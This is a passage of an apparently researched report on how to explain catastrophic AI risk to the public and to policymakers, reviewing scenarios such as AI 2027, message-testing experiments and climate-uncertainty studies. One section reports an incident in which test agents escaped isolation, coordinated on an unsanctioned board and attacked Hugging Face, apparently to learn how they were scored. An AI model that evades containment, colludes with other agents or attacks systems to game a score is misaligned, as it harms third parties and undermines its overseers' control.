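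Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors were highly uncertain, but hoped that such a detailed story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare. The AI Futures Project has also challenged people who propose AI policies to put them through "scenario scrutiny", which means working out how they would fare in a concrete sequence of events. This can reveal problems with a proposal that sounds reasonable. For example, someone who proposes that companies should stop if a system turns out to be dangerous would have to write down who notices the danger, who decides to stop, and what a competitor does the following week.

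This use of scenarios doesn't depend on the exact story being likely. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### Who saw it, and what they may have taken from it

In the scenario's first few weeks, almost a million people visited its web page and 166,000 watched an interview about it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The team also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and US Vice President J. D. Vance reportedly read the scenario. It reached far more people than most writing about AI risk, but visitors may not have finished reading it, and nobody appears to have tested what readers understood.

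One article about the scenario, published on two large Chinese platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, shows how a reader could miss the point. Its headline was that superintelligent AI takes over the world in 2027 and humans become NPCs (the background characters in a video game). The headline kept the date and the most dramatic outcome but left out the second ending and the authors' uncertainty. Headline writers exaggerate in any format, but a list of premises would not have given them a year to use.

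Some commentators praised the scenario's detail and its value as a planning exercise, while others found its timeline implausibly fast. A commenter on the call for scenario scrutiny asked who the intended audience was and to whom people should submit their proposals. Kokotajlo's team has talked to general audiences, policy experts and AI researchers, who may need different things from a scenario. A newcomer may need only the few steps that the argument depends on, rather than every assumption, which a planner may want.

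People criticize detailed scenarios for two opposite reasons. Some find them unreal, like science fiction. Others worry that they are too persuasive, because readers absorbed in a good story stop questioning its steps. Tversky and Kahneman make a version of the second criticism when they warn that scenarios often provide "illusory insight."

Leaving out the details has drawbacks too. One forum writer describes a familiar exchange in which someone suggests AI could kill everyone with nanobots, someone else explains why that is implausible, and defenders of the argument reply that the critic has missed the point. The writer thinks people who make the argument should say exactly how AI would kill everyone.

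MIRI replies that being unable to predict the method is no reason for optimism. It thinks most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing the method doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. Similarly, a beginner playing Stockfish can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. But the beginner has good evidence that Stockfish is better at chess, and sceptics dispute whether there is comparable evidence about AI. One implausible story therefore doesn't refute the argument, but critics are right to ask for at least one route that they can examine.

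### Checking the scenario against events

Readers can see when a dated scenario turns out to be wrong. *AI 2027* predicts particular developments at particular times, unlike the premise "developers will build or select the systems for high competence", which has no deadline. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that AI progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 its estimate was closer to 75%.

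At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after about 46 months. At 75%, it would happen after 40. These figures assume a constant pace, but in the scenario progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research.

The grade is good evidence that the scenario's timeline was too fast but its general direction was recognisable. It is much weaker evidence about the ending, because the early predictions cover developments such as the growth of AI capabilities, while the loss of control comes later. The invented eight-step story shows how much early success should count. If the first three steps happen, the chance of the whole story nearly doubles, from 17% to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though the other five steps are no more likely than before.

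A reader could easily make too much of the early successes or of a missed date. If 2028 arrives without a catastrophe, some people who remember only the title may decide that the risk was imaginary. To prevent this, the writer of a dated scenario could state in advance which developments would count against the argument and which would only change the schedule. The plateau scenario in CFG's collection can be checked in the same way, because in it progress runs into a "data wall" by 2026.

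### Good stories and believable ones

Most people's stories about the end of humanity come from films and novels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002 that this could produce what he called a good-story bias. People find a future plausible partly because it is familiar, and the familiar futures are those that make good stories. Bostrom pointed out that audiences have seen many films in which heroes fight off an invasion, but few in which humanity goes extinct without warning. Extinction without warning might be much more probable, but it would make a less entertaining film. He suggested that people should correct for this bias by judging boring scenarios more likely and dramatic ones less likely.

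Bostrom did not test his hypothesis about how people judge futures. If he is right, scenario writers have a reason to distrust any scene that improves the plot. A long struggle between people and machines gives the audience characters to care about, but in many versions of the argument for catastrophic AI risk, people notice the danger too late to fight back. Scenarios in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI make even duller stories.

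The "mom test", which comes from an online forum, is whether an extinction story would seem believable to the writer's mother, or to anyone else with no interest in the subject. The proposer thinks such a story should avoid engineered diseases, boiling oceans and an AI that can talk people into anything, because more conventional methods are more believable. The proposer accepts that some of the excluded events could happen, but a listener who has to accept both an unfamiliar weapon and an unfamiliar kind of AI has two things they don't understand.

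Several readers suggested stories that might pass the test. In one, people are excitable and afraid of falling behind, so they put AI in charge of industry and the military. In another, firms become more automated and wreck the climate, while lobbying and automated defences prevent anyone from stopping them. Both begin with human decisions, which newcomers may find easier to believe than a machine that acts on its own.

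One commenter objected to leaving out engineered diseases, because they are among the most important dangers. He said he had discussed them in 2023 with British civil servants, who took the threat seriously. He also thought that the AI in a story would not need to persuade everyone. It could confuse most people, bribe or threaten many others, and fully convince only a few. The proposer answered that these might be good arguments but would not convince his mother.

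The disagreement is partly about how much time the explainer has. In a long conversation, an explainer can establish that engineered diseases are dangerous and then add AI, but in two minutes the listener may reject the story before hearing the explanation. Conventional events are probably safer when time is short, although the evidence is a few people's impressions from conversations.

The mom test also measures only whether a story seems plausible. A listener could find automated factories believable and still not know why the AI that runs them would pursue a goal nobody intended. And a writer who always chooses the most believable route builds Bostrom's bias into the explanation, since listeners will learn about the routes that already fit their expectations. The writer could correct for this by telling the conventional story first and then naming the routes it leaves out.

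### A test of scenario against argument

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand *AI 2027*, or any similar scenario, better than an abstract version of the same argument. Field and Wilson each included a story among their texts, but measured only changes in opinion.

A better experiment would randomly assign newcomers to one of three texts of equal length: the premises alone, the premises illustrated by one detailed scenario, or the premises illustrated by several short ones. All three groups would answer the same questions about the argument, and some participants would answer them again a few months later.

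The researchers could also test whether people distinguish the chance of this particular story happening from the overall risk. Following the wording that worked best in the health survey, they could ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many AI causes a catastrophe in any way, and in how many it happens exactly as in the text. The second number can't be larger than the first, so researchers could score the answers without taking a side on the risk.

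Another question would test for the opposite mistake: "Suppose experts prove that no AI system could make the disease in this story. According to the argument, what happens to the overall risk?" Answers would earn one point for saying that the risk falls and another for saying that it doesn't disappear, because other routes remain. People who had read several short scenarios might find this question easier but might also remember less of each scenario.

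## Named victims, everyday harms and personal stories

Besides describing a dated sequence of events, an explainer can make AI risk concrete by describing what happens to one person, starting with a harm people already worry about, or asking people to imagine the risk in their own lives. Researchers have tested each of these last three approaches. They measured how worried people became, how close the risk felt or what people supported, but none measured what people understood.

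### One victim or many

People often do more to help a single named person than a large group they know only as a number, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, looked for the same effect in messages about AI. They wrote two short stories about each of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story was about an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

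Both kinds of story raised concern, but stories about an individual raised it slightly more, by 0.06 (p = .016). If that figure is in points on the rating scale, it is equivalent to six in every hundred readers of those stories choosing an answer one step higher. A study with almost 1,800 participants can detect differences too small to matter much to someone writing an explainer.

Ward and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. About two-thirds of the difference in concern passed through how vivid readers found the story, and almost none through how controllable the risk seemed. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the researchers controlled only which story people read, so some readers may have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

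A figure caption in the public summary gives the opposite result, that readers found the stories about individuals less vivid. The caption is probably a mistake, because the summary's text and statistics agree with each other, and the caption would fit the statistics only if vivid stories made people less concerned.

*The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports that earlier studies of donations had generally found that appeals with one victim worked better than appeals with many, while studies of support for policies had generally found the reverse. The paper's own experiments found no difference. People who explain AI risk usually want support for a policy, so a technique that raises donations may not work for them.

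Catastrophic AI risk also has no victims yet. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that their most compelling story was about an imaginary victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, while the others drew on news reports. An invented victim can apparently hold readers' attention. But this is only one story, and a nerve agent is frightening regardless of the victim.

The nerve agent story is also about misuse. It can show what a weapon does to a person and that AI might help someone make it. A story about loss of control would have to explain why a system acted against everyone's wishes, which a description of the victim's suffering cannot do.

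One commenter on the study wrote that concern may be a good stand-in for success if people understand something true about the world, but is a poor target otherwise. Another, replying to Ward and colleagues on a different forum, doubted that the result applied to existential risk, saying that specific details about an AI takeover seem to backfire. Neither commenter offered data.

### Jobs first, extinction last

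Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which subjects would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages of similar length.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. On an ordinary rating scale, people can give every message a high mark. MaxDiff forces them to choose. A simple way to score a message is:

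score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

With 1,063 people, each message appears about 3,500 times. If people pick a message as most compelling 1,400 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score is (1,400 − 500) / 3,500, or about 0.26.

The method ranks messages against one another but does not measure how much any of them affects people. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores for all the messages balance out at zero. An audience that found all 18 messages alarming could produce the same scores as one that found them all dull.

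Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people were not rejecting every message about mass death. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as telling a story or citing a consensus. This fits the suggestion by Hou and colleagues that readers respond more to what a text says about AI than to whether it describes AI in human terms. But three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message about mental health did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average, and a weak message about extinction could have done the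 same. The mental health message was a first-person story in which an AI therapist makes the speaker doubt what is real, so a personal story doesn't always work.

The choices do not show whether anyone understood the messages. As with AI Impacts' argument about music, a respondent could find a message about jobs compelling without learning anything from it.

The choices also don't show what people would do, since nobody in the test had to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own work as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the top-ranked theme may not be the best at getting people to act, and the test was meant to find the one that is.

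The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want to build public demand for AI regulation. Their paper, a preprint from November 2025, predates the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people who warn about loss of control a real event to describe.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of existential-risk warnings have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain.

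One group of participants saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

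The table gives the changes after people saw the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
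| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the three studies tested 69 preregistered hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Only the bottom row offers any support for the distraction argument. The drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care much less about present harms, but they cannot show what years of news coverage would do.

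The headlines about extinction also raised people's estimates of what AI could do, although Trippenbach and colleagues later found that existential risk was the least compelling theme they tested. These results are compatible, because a message can rank last and still change readers' minds.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi interprets the findings as showing that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings show more specifically that people thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, but rated the impact of each about the same if it happened. A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, makes this point and adds that it is reasonable to think a future catastrophe less likely than a harm that is already happening.

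The post quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, whose opinions Hoes and Gilardi studied, and distracting the groups that campaign for policies. He does not think those groups have been distracted either, because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

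One commenter on the post objected that warnings about jobs might reduce concern about extinction, even if warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about jobs. A writer who plans to begin with everyday harms needs to know whether this happens, but the published article concentrates on the effect of extinction warnings.

*What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M.'s longer report on the October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, offers some indirect evidence. People rated their concern about 16 issues, and those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation was 0.48, so two worries typically shared about a quarter of their variation. Some of this overlap may come from people who choose high numbers for everything.

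People who fear for their jobs are therefore probably a little more worried than average about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. But they may not be able to explain the danger, and a message about jobs may not make them more worried about it.

The survey also found that 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. This complicates the advice to make every risk personal. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to themselves, and people may remember a personal message better. But many already worry about AI without expecting it to hurt them.

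### Stories about the reader's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine, a program that helps people write about their own lives under a future policy. This makes a risk more personal than a story about a stranger can. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the program uses the answers to write the opening of a story and predict how the policy would affect them. It suggests a few words whenever they pause. It does not describe their feelings, because early users objected when it did.

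In a second experiment, the researchers used the program to explain satellite cybersecurity. Some participants spent about seven minutes using it to write about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Others read a NATO workshop's scenario about the same danger, or used the program to write about something unrelated. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one on science funding concerned AI risk. The table compares their results in standard deviations.

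| Effect of co-writing a personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

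The program made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellite cybersecurity far more than attitudes to science funding. A campaigner who measured only closeness would not have predicted this difference.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. The researchers also measured attitudes with different questions in the two experiments, which could account for some of the difference. If they are right about existing opinions, personal stories about AI risk might change attitudes most among people who have not yet heard much about it, who also most need to learn how the risk works.

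Participants' comments bear more directly on comprehension. About a third of the substantive positive comments on the satellite story mentioned everyday dependencies or weaknesses that the participant had noticed, often that card and phone payments rely on satellites. Working through an ordinary evening apparently helped some people see connections they had missed. A similar exercise about AI could teach the step about access by asking people to list everything an AI system at their workplace can already open, send or pay for.

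But the personal story sometimes hid the cause of the problem. About 13 of the 78 substantive complaints about the satellite story were that it described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. In the science experiment, some people became absorbed in their own medical troubles and lost sight of funding. A story about someone losing access to their bank account after an AI takeover could likewise describe the result of losing control without showing how people lost it.

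Specific details also gave people reasons to doubt the stories. In the science story, the 14-month wait for a specialist was the second most common subject of both praise and complaint. Some people found that it made the consequences feel real, while others thought the wait was unrealistically long or did not believe that funding cuts would cause it. In two cases, the satellite program added false personal details, such as a telephone call to an aunt who had died.

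### A real incident to point to

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

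The last detail is the most useful for an explainer because it documents that the agents attacked in pursuit of something connected to their score, not out of hatred or a wish for freedom. The incident also shows why access matters, since the agents could do harm only after getting past the barriers around them.

The attack was not a loss of control in the sense Bengio and colleagues use, because people contained the agents. An explainer that presents it as a small AI takeover would teach people the wrong definition. A more accurate one would describe the attack as an early part of the chain and explain what would have to be different for people to fail to stop it, such as more capable agents or access to more important systems.

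In its focus groups, Engagious used the Hugging Face incident to connect familiar harms to catastrophic ones. The script it recommends starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then tells the story of the incident, moves on to future dangers, and ends with proposed regulations such as government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The firm reports that the incident persuaded participants more than the earlier warnings from company leaders had, and that many were horrified. But it gives no scores, and it seems to have kept the same order in both rounds, so we can't tell from the results whether starting with everyday harms helped. A group that heard about Hugging Face first might have reacted just as strongly.

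Engagious describes the incident as an AI model "escaping" its sandbox (a closed environment for running software) and engaging in deception. Listeners may think this means the system wanted to be free. A script could avoid this by adding: "The agents were trying to find out how the test was being scored, and nobody had told them to attack another company."

In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies people support after seeing an explainer therefore don't show whether they understood it. Someone may favour a kill switch because they distrust technology companies or because it sounds sensible, even if they can't explain why a capable system might resist being switched off.

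### Everyday harms or the catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships. They hope public anger about these will lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, which could also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political programme. They accept that the process could stall at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots, and that campaigners would have to deliberately connect these issues to wider risks.

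That plan could succeed politically without anyone learning about loss of control. A voter can demand independent audits to protect children, and the audits may still catch a dangerous system. This may be enough for a campaigner who only wants the audits.

Explaining AI risk through everyday harms becomes a problem when those harms and catastrophic risk need different remedies. One commenter on the forum post about complementary worries argues that people who see jobs or bias as the real problem will try to fix that while companies keep building more powerful systems. A government could retrain every displaced worker, for example, without reducing the chance that a system has a goal nobody intended. The commenter would rather halt development, which they think would help with both kinds of harm. People who think safety can improve gradually would disagree, but they too need voters who can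 tell which problem a proposal addresses.

Worrying about losing a job to AI introduces people to only part of the argument that humans could lose control of it. A person who fears being replaced already accepts that AI systems may become as capable as people, and may also see how firms could hand over decisions one at a time. But an AI system that takes someone's job is usually doing what its owner wants. The argument most explainers try to convey depends on a system doing something nobody wants, and worrying about unemployment gives people no reason to consider that possibility.

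Some everyday harms more closely resemble loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues describe chatbots that can manipulate vulnerable people, including children, because developers have optimised them to keep users engaged. Engagement is a stand-in for what people need, and optimising for it causes harm that nobody intended. The theme of children came second in their ranking, but it may be a better introduction to loss of control than jobs, which came first. Like the other comparisons in the table, this is an inference from the structure of the arguments.

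| Starting point | What it shares with the argument for loss of control | What the explainer still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Systems become highly capable, and people hand decisions to them | A system may pursue a goal that nobody intended |
| A chatbot harms a child by keeping them talking | Developers reward an imperfect stand-in and get a harmful result | A more capable system might resist correction |
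| Criminals use AI for scams | Access to capable AI can be dangerous | Harm does not require a malicious user |
| Agents attack Hugging Face during a test | A system can do harm in pursuit of a score, without malice | People might be unable to regain control next time |

A writer who starts with jobs could state the missing step: "When a company replaces its staff with AI, the system is doing what the company wants. Now suppose the system has learned to pursue something slightly different, and the company has already dismissed the people who could have noticed." The second sentence connects the familiar worry about jobs to the unfamiliar one about losing control. Without it, readers may think that "losing control to AI" means that a few companies will own everything.

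Stating the catastrophic risk directly avoids this confusion and takes less time. No experiment on AI directly supports Trippenbach and colleagues' objection about reminders of death. Hoes and Gilardi found that direct warnings raised people's estimates of what AI could do without consistently reducing their concern about present harms. On this evidence, the direct approach has smaller drawbacks than its critics fear, although it may attract fewer people.

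A direct warning can also lead people to reject the whole risk because one scenario seems implausible, a complaint made in the forum post. Everyday harms are harder to dismiss because they have already happened. A writer can use one to show that the first steps of the argument are real, but only if the harm is an example of those steps. A teenager's conversations with a chatbot may be such an example, but a closed factory probably isn't.

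## Formats for policymakers

A member of parliament may have half an hour for a meeting about AI, and a minister may read only an adviser's one-page summary of a much longer document. Either may soon have to vote on a law or approve a budget, then defend the decision in public. An explainer for policymakers therefore has to make sense even after someone else has summarised it, and help them choose between options.

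In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) gave high-ranking US federal employees a list of ten barriers to using evidence, including a lack of time or funding. The employees most often chose uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action and difficulty interpreting what evidence-based recommendations imply. These may be bigger obstacles than lack of time, and a shorter document would not necessarily help with either.

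Technical knowledge is also scarce in government. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites a workshop at which regulators from several British industries said they had too few technical experts and struggled to recruit people with a background in AI. This is evidence about staffing and does not show what officials can understand.

Researchers have tested that more directly with climate science and government programmes. Like AI risk, climate change involves long-range projections, uncertain probabilities and political stakes, but applying the results to AI is still an inference.

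### Graphs that delegates misread

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments. In *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts*, Fischer, Schütte and colleagues (2018) tested three graphs from the health chapter of an IPCC report on 58 people at the 2016 United Nations climate conference in Marrakesh. They gave the same questions to 82 students in a mathematics lecture in Heidelberg. People could answer by reading information off the graphs, without inferring anything new.

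| Question | Attendees correct | Students correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option could reduce risk the most? | 50% | 77% | 25% |
| How does temperature affect work output? | 51% | 50% | 25% |
| Which intervention is most cost-effective for health? | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Which of two measures is more cost-effective? | 26% | 15% | 50% |
| By how much? | 14% | 24% | Near 0% |

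On average, attendees got 33% right and students 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would have produced about 25%.

On the fourth question, both groups did worse than chance. Cost-effectiveness on that graph decreased from left to right, but about three-quarters of the attendees chose the measure on the right as more cost-effective. The axis also used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same number. One measure was 10,000 times as cost-effective as the other (the researchers also accepted 1,000), but the most common answer among attendees was 2, roughly what the distance would mean on an ordinary scale.

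Attendees could not tell which graphs they had misread. On the third question, they were 63% sure of their answers on average, but only 22% answered correctly. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.10), and the correlation was only slightly stronger among the students (0.29). An official who calls a graph clear may therefore have misunderstood it.

Fischer and colleagues describe the study as a pilot. The attendees were volunteers who got no reward for correct answers, and only 15 of them worked in politics, government or diplomacy. Two years later, Fischer et al. (2020) wrote that research on how people interpret climate graphs was still limited.

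McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, studied a graph from an IPCC summary written for policymakers. They interviewed 43 people for about 50 minutes each, including Swiss members of parliament, government administrators, journalists and academics. Three were climate scientists.

The graph had a coloured line for each scenario, or possible path for the world's emissions, and shading around each line to show how much climate models differed. It therefore showed two kinds of uncertainty. The gaps between the lines depended largely on what societies choose to do, and the width of the shading depended on how well scientists can predict the climate's response.

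None of the 40 people who were not climate scientists could clearly separate the two. Most had understood the difference between a scenario and a model before they saw the graph, and most could read a temperature off it. But they tended to think each line was a different model, so they concluded that scientists were very unsure. One Swiss MP thought the graph was for scientists, "because nobody else understands it and nobody else has the patience".

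Many interviewees also mistook the lowest line for the best available outcome. It came from an idealised calculation that held greenhouse gas concentrations at their 2000 level. The interviewees saw the graph and its caption without the surrounding text, and McMahon and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to policymakers in general.

Policymakers could mistake differences in assumptions for scientific disagreement when they compare estimates of AI risk. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene, whereas the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers has no such condition. Part of the gap may reflect different expectations about what governments will do. An official who treats all of it as scientific disagreement may decide to wait for better science, even though what governments do is partly up to officials. A clearer chart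 would put estimates that assume no new safeguards in one panel and those that assume particular safeguards in another.

### Decision aids

Even officials who can read the figures may not give them much weight. Toma and Bell tested this in 2021 with 192 employees of 22 US government agencies. Each employee saw six invented programmes and stated the highest cost they would support for each. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome (such as health) or only an intermediate step.

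They combined these details into a single measure of impact and calculated the elasticity of the officials' valuations:

elasticity = percentage change in valuation / percentage change in impact

An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials valued a programme with twice the impact twice as highly. The actual figure was 0.33.

The researchers then tested two aids, and both made officials more sensitive to impact. One showed two similar programmes side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted a programme's total cost into the annual cost per person affected.

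| Presentation | Elasticity | Valuation of a programme with ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as high |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as high |
| Two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as high |

If the elasticities are constant, they imply the values in the last column, and doubling the impact would raise the valuation by about 26%. The official summary, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, gives 33%, which applies the elasticity to a doubling as if it were a small increase.

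A low elasticity is not necessarily a mistake, since an official may value launching a programme for political reasons, however many people it reaches. But the calculator changed valuations without adding new information, so preferences alone cannot explain the change. Toma and Bell think the officials found it hard to turn several features of a programme into one amount of money. A similar experiment with 500 members of the American public found an even lower elasticity (0.21), which the aids roughly doubled.

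None of these valuations had a right answer, so the study measured how officials used information, not whether they understood it. *What policymakers want* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its participants compare tables describing two programmes and choose which, if any, to recommend. The tables differ in details such as cost, sample size and whether the evidence came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. A participant could choose the programme tested in a randomised experiment without knowing what such an experiment rules out.

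Side-by-side presentation would be easy to use for AI policy. A briefing could compare mandatory safety tests with a rival proposal, such as compulsory incident reporting, in a table showing which step in the argument each addresses, its cost, and what it would miss. An official could then see, for example, that incident reports come too late for an irreversible catastrophe.

A calculator would be riskier, because its result would depend on a disputed probability. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points. It saves 1,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each. If it lowers the chance by only 0.001 points, each life saved costs $10 million. An official who saw only one of these results couldn't tell how much it depends on the assumed probability, so the calculator would need to show several to avoid being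 misleading.

### What readers think "very unlikely" means

Reports for governments often express probabilities in words. The IPCC gives its words fixed meanings. For example, "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois what probability each of 13 IPCC sentences was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, and some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The others saw a numerical range beside the word in each sentence.

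| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Letting participants open the table of definitions helped only a little, so putting definitions in an appendix may not be enough.

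Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. But the median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17%, so at least half of these readers gave a figure above the printed limit. The wording may partly explain this, since one sentence described it as very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) also found, across 24 countries and 17 languages, that people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended. Numerical ranges helped in every country. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC did, and 40% did so when they saw the numbers, so most people still misread them. The participants were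 members of the public, and policymakers who read such reports regularly might do better.

In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting, Budescu (2016) recommends always printing a numerical range beside each probability word. He also suggests changing the words' definitions to match how people already use them. He and his colleagues derived new definitions from American participants' everyday usage and checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

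Stating a probability as a number doesn't help if readers disagree about what it refers to. The 2009 team pointed out that readers of an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation may differ over what counts as large or abrupt. "Catastrophic" has the same problem, since the experts who estimated the probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 used a threshold far below extinction.

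A writer must also choose whether to state the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. Barrett and colleagues recommend "a 10% chance of harm" over "a 90% chance of no harm", citing medical research in which the reassuring wording made patients more willing to accept a treatment. But their advice replaces a wording that encourages people to take risks with one that discourages them. The wording of success and failure rates also made a large difference to physicians in the study of clinical trial displays. A briefing meant to inform could give both figures.

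### One sentence about AI in three versions

The following sentences all use the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Version | Sentence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | "It is very unlikely that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." | How unlikely, according to whom, and whether experts agree |
| Words and a range | "It is very unlikely (5–10%) that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." | Where the range comes from and whose estimates fall inside it |
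| Range, source and disagreement | "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median chance of 5–10%, depending on the wording, that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They disagreed widely: on one wording the median was 5% but the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Critics object to how the survey framed the question." | When it might happen, which policies the researchers assumed, and whether AI researchers can predict such things |

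The words-only version could lead officials to overestimate the risk or to dismiss it. If they read "very unlikely" as the Illinois participants did, many would think of a figure near 33%, far higher than the survey's. Others might take the phrase as advice to ignore the risk, but whether a risk can be ignored depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Few people would board a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing, even though they could reasonably ignore a 5% chance of rain.

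The second version corrects the number but introduces a new error. "5–10%" looks like the range of expert opinion, but it is only the range of median answers to differently worded questions. Many researchers gave estimates outside it.

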